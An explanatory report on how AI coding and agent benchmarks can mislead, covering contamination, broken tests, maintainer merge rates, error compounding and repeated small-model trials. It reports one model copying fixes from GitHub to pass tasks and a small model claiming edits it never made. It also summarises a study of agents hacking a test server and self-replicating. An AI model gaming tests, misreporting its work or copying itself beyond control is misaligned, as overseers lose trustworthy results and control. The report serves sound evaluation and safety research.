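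Bad tests and contamination can therefore combine to rank a weaker model above a stronger one, rather than cancel out. Suppose that the tests for 16 of 100 tasks require a name that the description omits. Model A can fix 90% of the bugs but wasn't trained on the projects' later code, so it fails all 16 tasks and scores about 76%. Model B can fix only 80% of the bugs, but it was trained on that code and reproduces the names, so it still scores 80%.

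Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common such memories are. They showed models a task's number and a few fragments of its description, without any code, and revealed more fragments each round. Human experts judged whether the answers contained details missing from the prompts. Every model showed some evidence of memory on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

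The 65% includes cases in which a model merely named the right file or function, which it can sometimes guess. For example, a report about usernames in Django points fairly clearly to the file `validators.py`. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives an idea of how often such guesses succeed, citing an earlier experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench projects and up to 53% on others. The 18% is better evidence because exact lines of code are much harder to guess.

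Chen and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with the projects raises scores. They disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, and checked that the programs still behaved the same way. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect. The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so the researchers repeated the experiment with tasks created after the models' release. The agents needed more steps on these disguised tasks, but their scores stayed about the same, so familiarity is the more likely explanation for the earlier fall.

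But familiarity with a project can be a legitimate advantage. A programmer who has used Django for years will fix its bugs faster than a newcomer, and a firm that uses Django benefits from a model that knows it well. For a firm with private code, the score on the disguised projects is the better guide.

Contamination may matter less for newer models. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete distinctive snippets of the project's code, which they took as a sign that it had seen the project in training, and if the fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended. Without these tasks, the ten best entries on the public ranking lost more than a fifth of their success rate on tasks of medium difficulty. A rate of 50%, for example, would fall below 40%. The loss shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from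 2025. But a model may not remember a fix that was in its training data, and the remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons. Removing contaminated tasks also does not remove the model's general familiarity with the project, which may be why Chen and colleagues still found large effects in recent models.

According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks its models for signs of memorised SWE-bench tasks and leaves the suspect tasks out of its main scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

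### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presents 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, some of them commercial and closed to the public. The tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench and could take a professional hours or days. Most published scores come from the 731 public tasks, on which the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That recommendation lasted until July 2026, five months later, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review of these by AI agents under a researcher's supervision found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate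 omits any faults there.

Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that accepted only one particular solution or requirements that the description left out. Some descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents judged them to be the main fault in 4.1%.

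A model can still pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 70%, but the best one scored 80.3%. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, good guesses or memorization could explain those passes.

Some models also looked up the answers. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leading model that copied fixes directly from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked its access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for nearly 16 percentage points on the full benchmark.

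Dan and colleagues, at the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, set out to repair the benchmark. With 23 engineers, who worked for 404 hours, they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. When an engineer changed a description, a second one who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix had to solve it from the new text alone. The researchers kept the change only if that solution passed the tests. They counted each task once, under its main fault:

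| Main fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description omits | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| The grading software or its setup is faulty | Too low | 228 | 19 |
| The description gives away the solution or the tests | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little | Too high | 1 | 33 |
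| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is far above OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes many small repairs. In 223 tasks, for example, the engineers changed only the grading files, often to run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. The total therefore does not mean that two thirds of the original tasks were unusable. Most of the faults in the table made scores too low.

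One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses. If Vuls could not read the name of a Mac application, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Two agent setups wrote code that did this and returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After the researchers added to the description that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems they tried solved the task.

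On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems, built on Anthropic's smaller Haiku 5.5 model, solved 87.2%. The original tests had therefore substantially understated the systems' ability. But the repaired tasks are unusually clear, so a model can score 99% without having to notice a gap in its instructions and ask about it. The public fixes are also older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the repair did not rule out models remembering them.

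Models with similarly high overall scores can perform very differently on difficult tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% overall and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 hardest tasks and Gemini 30. The researchers chose those tasks partly because several models had failed them, so the results exaggerate how hard programming is for the weaker models in general. Still, a buyer with difficult bugs would want to know about the difference.

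### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect set of tests checks only how code behaves. Maintainers also have to read the code, change it later and deal with its side effects. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified.

Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to merge it or request changes, and gave a main reason for any refusal. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a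 model had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, or stricter today than a few years ago. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches for these issues. Maintainers had merged all of them at the time, but now accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as the best achievable result and divided the models' merge rates by it. For example, if 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 25% of all its patches, the simple gap is 35 percentage points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to about 37% (25 ÷ 0.68) and reduces the gap to 23 points.

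After adjustment for inconsistent reviewers, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions, which they might fix in minutes. They rejected others for more serious faults, because the patch broke another part of the program or did not solve the reported problem, even though it had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were about quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was markedly worse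 on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR also tried a lower standard, in case the maintainers were being too strict. It counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automated tests.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take a person a similar amount of time, which makes the 50% point hard to locate.

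In the comparison with human patches, the human developers had usually revised their work after reviewers commented, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. Reviewers may also have recognised patches that were already part of their project, which would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. With better instructions or a chance to respond to a maintainer's objections, the models might have fixed many of the rejected patches.

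The size of the gap is also uncertain for other reasons. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so their results could reflect either the project's standards or the individual's. Automated scores rose faster over time than merge rates, but this difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time. The newest model in the study is about a year old, and later models may write tidier code.

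METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct repairs. METR checked patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, but it had not chosen those patches at random. Both findings can be true if many working patches that fail only because of an unfair test would still not meet a maintainer's standards. If METR's assumption is wrong, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

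Merge rates from ordinary use are often higher. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests submitted by agents on GitHub. Maintainers merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 59% from Anthropic's Claude Code and 43% from GitHub's Copilot. Across all agents, they merged 64% of bug fixes, a lower rate than for most other kinds of work. People choose which jobs to give an agent and can have it revise its work, and many may be merging changes into their own small projects. The figures therefore do not contradict METR's. They are also a poor way to rank the agents, because the agents' users and projects differ.

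Maintainers sometimes leave a fix unmerged for reasons other than the quality of its code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes from five agents. Failed tests and incomplete repairs were common among the unmerged fixes, but so were timing and workflow problems.

### From merged code to released software

Users benefit from a repair only when they receive a version of the program that contains it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI tools through each stage from writing code to releasing it. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers were not randomly assigned to use the tools, but the two groups had followed similar trends before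 adoption.

The researchers distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that the developer supervises; and agents that complete a task on their own. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. The total increase was about 140% with supervised agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions for users, by 30%.

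The gains shrink at almost every stage. Supervised agents alone raised the number of lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these agents cannot release software themselves. The 30% therefore reflects only the first two generations of tools, while the 180% reflects all three.

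Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If the output of the previous stage grows by a factor *A* and the further work stays the same, the output of the stage grows by a factor

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*.

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily more of that input can replace the further work. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3 and means that more input can hardly replace that work. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. At that point there is far more code than anyone can review, and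 each later stage reduces the gain again.

Demand may also limit the effect. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data do not show which.

These figures measure the output of people who use AI tools, so they are weak evidence of a model's ability. Suppose a firm has one engineer who must approve every release and is already fully occupied. If its coding model improves from solving half of all bugs to nearly all of them, the number of releases may not change. If the firm hired a second engineer to approve releases, the number could rise without any change in the model. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, so it is only a rough guide to what those companies would gain.

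## Why success on many steps does not follow from success on one

A model that fixes 95% of the bugs in a coding benchmark may still be unlikely to finish a longer job. Suppose a firm wants an agent to move its customer records to a new program. The job takes 20 steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job about 36% of the time.

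### How errors build up

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failed step ruins the job, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. For the customer records, this is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The same reasoning gives the number of steps *H* at which the chance of finishing falls to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. With *s* set at 50%, it gives these approximate values:

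| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

If each step succeeds or fails independently, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job that a model can finish half the time. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% therefore doubles that length, while raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, multiplies it by ten. A test of 100 short questions can hardly separate a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time, but in a job of 300 steps the first would succeed about 5% of the time and the second about 74%.

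If each step succeeds independently, a model that completes a task half the time needs a success rate per step of 50% for 1 step, 71% for 2, 84% for 4, 92% for 8 and 96% for 16. Each doubling in the number of steps takes a smaller improvement in that rate than the last, which may help explain how METR's time horizons could grow exponentially while gains on many short tests shrank.

### Noticing a mistake and trying again

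The formula treats every error as final, but agents can often correct their mistakes. An agent that runs a program and gets an error message can change the code and run it again. Suppose it notices a failed step with probability *c* and then repeats the step once, with the same chance of success as before. The step now succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*.

The first term covers the cases where the agent gets the step right on the first try. The second covers those where it fails, notices the error and succeeds on the retry.

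In a hypothetical example, model A gets 97% of steps right but never notices a mistake, so it finishes 20 steps 54% of the time. Model B gets 95% right on the first try, but it notices 80% of its failures and retries them once. This raises its success rate per step to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, so it finishes 20 steps about 79% of the time. Model B would rank below model A on a test of single steps, but it is a much better choice for a 20-step task.

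Model B overtakes model A once it detects more than about 42% of its failures. But if model A detected 80% of its failures, it would finish 87% of the time and lead again. The reversal therefore requires the weaker model to be better at recovering. The calculation also assumes that the agent can repeat a step safely and never wrongly changes a step that was right. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may detect the mistake and still be unable to get the money back.

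### How three models recovered from errors

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined recovery by reading the logs of 900 attempts at computer tasks. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor that also built the benchmark, the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI). Three models attempted ten tasks 30 times each, with new file names and data every time. They had at most 20 rounds per attempt and could use one tool per round. These are the numbers of successes in six of the tasks:

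| Task | Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a folder and two files | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Copy seven lines from a long text | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Count customers and average their ages from a data file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from four data files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Find one figure in a database of four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
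| Find one figure in a database of six tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |

On the task about customers' ages, Maverick's success depended almost entirely on correcting its own errors. It usually guessed the name of a column in the data file, guessed wrong and got an average age of 0.0. In 21 of its 22 successes, it then read its result back, looked up the real column names and corrected its code. Judged on its first attempt at the code, Maverick would have had one success in 30 instead of 22.

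Granite failed this task every time because it read the file and estimated the answers instead of running a program to calculate them. In one attempt at the simplest task, it left out the closing bracket of a command and received a message that the command was malformed. It tried 19 more times without fixing the error and ran out of rounds.

Roig concludes that size alone does not determine how reliable an agent is. The three models are weak evidence for this. Their scores on the full benchmark (58.5%, 74.6% and 92.2%) rise with size, as do Roig's ratings of how well they use error messages, so no smaller model outscores a larger one by recovering better from errors.

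DeepSeek V3 is better evidence. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as its successor, V3.1, but it scored only 59.4%, barely more than Granite, which is about a twentieth of its size. Something other than size must explain the gain of 33 percentage points from V3 to V3.1. Roig credits further training on agent tasks, but concedes that it is impossible to trace a behaviour to a particular method because developers don't disclose how they train their models.

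Instructions can also make a model less likely to skip a step. Granite tended to guess the names of database tables instead of looking them up. When a version of the four-table task included an instruction to look them up first, its successes rose from 13 in 30 to 30 in 30. Granite had been able to do every step but had often left one out. All three models date from 2025 and ran without the written reasoning that many newer models produce before they act, so today's models may fail less often or in other ways.

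### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A mistake that produces no error message can stay in the agent's record, which the model rereads at every later step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that fails did not correctly carry out instructions it already had.

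The first experiments used open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first, an advantage that a single-step test would have missed.

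The models also became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so they did not count old errors again. The decline could have come from the growing length of the record of earlier turns or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced that record with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

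Models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record of earlier answers contained no errors, and worse still as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They suspect that it arises because language models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a record full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long records well but were still affected by the errors in them.

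For a model with this weakness, *p*^*n* is too high if *p* comes from a test of single steps. But Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show the weakness. At turn 100, they were as accurate when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Deleting older turns from the record also helped models that did not reason in writing, though this works only if the job can continue from its latest state. Telling models to check their own totals was less successful. The checks lengthened the record and added more steps that could fail, and the models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

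Models could also do more in a single reply when they wrote out their reasoning. When required to succeed 80% of the time, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have replaced all three. Addition is also much simpler than office work, where an agent must choose what to do next.

The researchers looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by examining failed attempts from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the pattern appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They acknowledge that judging which steps in such attempts are correct is partly subjective.

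### Splitting a job and voting on each step

If every step starts with a clean record, the model can't copy its earlier mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined this idea with voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 20 disks take 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

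Meyerson and colleagues had the model make one move per request. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The system repeated the request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It didn't count replies that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

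Suppose the correct answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 99.9%, roughly the accuracy the researchers measured, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion moves and gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. If *p* is 99%, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance of a perfect solution, but a four-vote lead raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows very slowly with the number of steps, so even a very long task needs only a few votes per step.

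The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, which does not write out its reasoning first. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, would have cost less, but they did not run the full puzzle with it.

This is strong evidence that a small error rate need not limit the length of a job. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps beforehand, so the result is not evidence that a small model can plan a long job. They point out that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can follow a known procedure for a very long time.

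### Jobs that resist splitting

Voting works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places on a narrow board. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, making one move per request with voting, solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side but only 16% with 12.

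The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It typically left out a piece when it had to copy a long row of identical ones. More votes can't correct an error like this. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer otherwise, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it must lead by ten.

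Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the model more context. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system combined the predictions. The success rate with 12 pieces a side rose from 16% to 56%, but the model produced more than four times as much text. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these errors.

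A job is therefore easy to split if people can list the steps in advance, a short description of the current state is enough for each step, and software can tell when two answers agree. Entering 10,000 invoices into a database nearly meets these conditions. Fixing a bug in a large program is hard to split because the agent must first find the relevant code, and each test result can change what it should do next. Writing a sales proposal is also hard to split, since two good paragraphs rarely match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models do the splitting themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave open how many important jobs can be divided this finely.

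### One success in three tries, or three in three

If a job can't be split, a firm can still have the agent attempt the whole job several times. By the earlier formulas for pass@k and pass^k, an agent that succeeds on 33% of attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. It has only about a 4% chance of succeeding all three times, as unattended work would require.

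The 70% is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run the tests on three versions of a repair and keep the one that passes. If nobody checks and the firm uses the first result, the chance that it works is still 33%.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the standard estimates also require every attempt to start from the same position, so earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged. An agent that books the wrong flight breaks this condition because its next attempt starts with that booking in place. The cost of a success should also include the failed attempts and the time people spend on review. At $1 per attempt and a success rate of 33%, each success costs about $3 before review.

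A few attempts are not enough to measure a low success rate. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures do not prove that it can't do the job. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also warns that an estimated success rate of zero does not prove inability. Many evaluators run each task only once, and according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), they rarely report the number of runs.

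The figures of 70% and 4% describe one job with a fixed chance of success. Across many jobs, the gap is often narrower, because an agent can do some nearly every time and others almost never. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), for example, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 analytical tasks. It completed 54% of them at least once and 31% all three times.

Models can differ greatly in how reliably they repeat a success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of its attempts. If it had had a 58% chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, but its estimated chance of doing so, averaged over the tasks, was 47%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 18%. Astra is the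 safer choice for unattended work, while Kimi K3 may suit a firm that can check the results and pay for many attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 87%, but it was half as likely as Sol to succeed 20 times in a row.

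## Small models tried repeatedly on whole tasks

A buyer who doubts she can answer her question from published scores can give a model the whole job several times and count how often it finishes. This is cheap with small models, some of which run on a laptop. Two sets of such trials, one with a short job and one with a long job, include enough well-known models to compare the counts with published scores.

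### A small code change, ten times over

Simon Couch builds coding agents for users of the programming language R, who often ask him whether they can run one on a small model on their own computer. *Local models are not there (yet)* (Couch, 2025) describes a test he devised to show why he advised against it. The test has a single task, in which the user pastes in a few lines of code from a real program and asks the agent to move them into a separate function. The agent has to find the file that contains the lines, read it, write the new function and replace the old lines with a call to it. A run succeeds if the agent changes that file and the edited code passes the program's own tests.

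Nine models tried the task ten times each, at a total cost of about $22. The three leading models succeeded in 80% to 100% of their runs. The three that Couch could run comfortably on his laptop never succeeded. Mistral 3.1 24B correctly described the steps but did not call the tools to carry them out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B called a few tools, formatted their inputs incorrectly and stopped. Qwen 3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to write the new function correctly but leave the old lines in place. It might have passed a test that asked only for the function's code.

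The zeros depend partly on which models Couch counted as local. Another Alibaba model, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, succeeded in seven of ten runs, but he left it out because it did not suit his laptop.

Four months later, *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) reported nine successes in ten for each of two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The "35B-A3B" in the Qwen model's name means that it has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). All 35 billion must fit in the computer's memory, but the model runs about as fast as one with 3 billion. Both models have more total parameters than the three that failed in December, so size may account for some of the improvement.

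GPT-5.4, one of the best models at the time, succeeded in only five of ten runs. Couch had set its written reasoning to the lowest level, and he warns against concluding that GPT-5.4 is a bad model. He also considers Gemma 4 a far less competent general programming partner than Claude Opus 4.6, though good enough for small tasks on a flight.

In September 2026 he looked for the smallest model that could do the task. Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, describes ten runs each with five models of 9 billion parameters or fewer:

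| Model | Successes | What happened in the failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8 | One run changed nothing; another lasted 59 minutes and left the file unreadable to R |
| Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 | Two runs left the file unchanged; two produced code that failed the tests |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 0 | The model read files and updated its plan but never edited anything, and usually reported that it had made the change |
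| LFM 2.5 2.6B | 0 | The model confused two file names that differ by one character and gave the tools malformed inputs |
| Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 0 | The model replied with suggested code and never used a tool |

IBM's Granite 4.2 8B had as many successes as GPT-4.1, one of the leading models in the December test. Most of the failures in the table have little to do with knowledge of R. The weakest models did not look for the right file, did not change it, or did not check whether they had changed it. Ornith also often made bad edits, including duplicated code, but it called tools 270 times over the ten runs and usually kept testing and repaired the edits before it stopped. Recovering from errors this way lets a model finish a job despite a poor success rate per step.

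The zero scores apply to these models as Couch ran them. To save memory, he compressed each parameter to about 4 bits, which can make a model less accurate. He turned off written reasoning for the Qwen model because it had used its whole text allowance on a short riddle without reaching an answer. Couch thinks some coding tasks might be possible in the same amount of memory with a harness that has shorter instructions, or with a larger, more compressed model.

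A count of successes also leaves out speed. Gemma 4 produced 53 tokens per second on Couch's laptop, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 does through Anthropic's service. Granite 4.2 8B took 2 hours and 10 minutes for its ten runs, and Couch says the delays would probably put him off using it regularly.

### How much ten runs can show

Granite 4.2 8B and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in eight of ten runs, but ten runs are too few to conclude that they are equally reliable. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate about 95% of the time. The simplest method calculates the range as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of runs. This works badly for small samples. For eight successes in ten, it gives a range of 55% to 105%. For no successes in ten, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies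 that the model can never succeed.

The Wilson interval works better. It contains every possible true rate *r* that satisfies

|*p* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

In other words, it keeps a true rate if the observed result would not be surprisingly far from it. Solving for *r* gives the two ends of the interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

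With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. The true success rates of Granite and GPT-4.1 could therefore both be close to 50%. Nine successes in ten give an interval of 60% to 98%, six give 31% to 83%, five give 24% to 76%, and none gives 0% to 28%.

Large differences are still clear. The gap between Gemma 4's nine successes and the zeros from December is too large to plausibly be luck. But Gemma 4's lead over GPT-5.4, nine successes to five, could be. If both models had the same chance of success, 14 successes in 20 runs would split at least that unevenly about 14% of the time. Couch would need about 200 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as that between success rates of 80% and 90%.

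Logs can give a better estimate of a model's success rate than pass counts alone. Granite 4.2 3B failed all ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. But its logs record 68 tool calls, none of them to a tool that edits files, so its true rate in this setup is probably close to zero.

The interval also covers only chance variation between runs of this one task. More runs would not show how Granite does on other code changes, which would have to be tested separately.

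### A longer job in a laboratory

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a longer job many more times. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a language model on it. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests. The researchers built the server themselves, gave it one simple weakness and no defences, and told the agent where to find it. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about attacks on real companies, but they are useful here because the job has many dependent steps and a clear end, and ten models attempted it dozens of times.

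This table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column gives Wilson intervals for the share of runs that ended with a working copy.

| Model | Runs | Broke in | Copied the model's files | Working copy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 65–90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) | 20–50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) | 22–47% |
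| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) | 10–33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) | 8–31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) | 5–29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) | 2–18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 (0%) | 0–4% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 0–8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0–13% |

Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single graphics card, finished a third of its runs, while GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, finished none of 47. Their intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The same is true of Opus 4.6's lead over every other model in the table.

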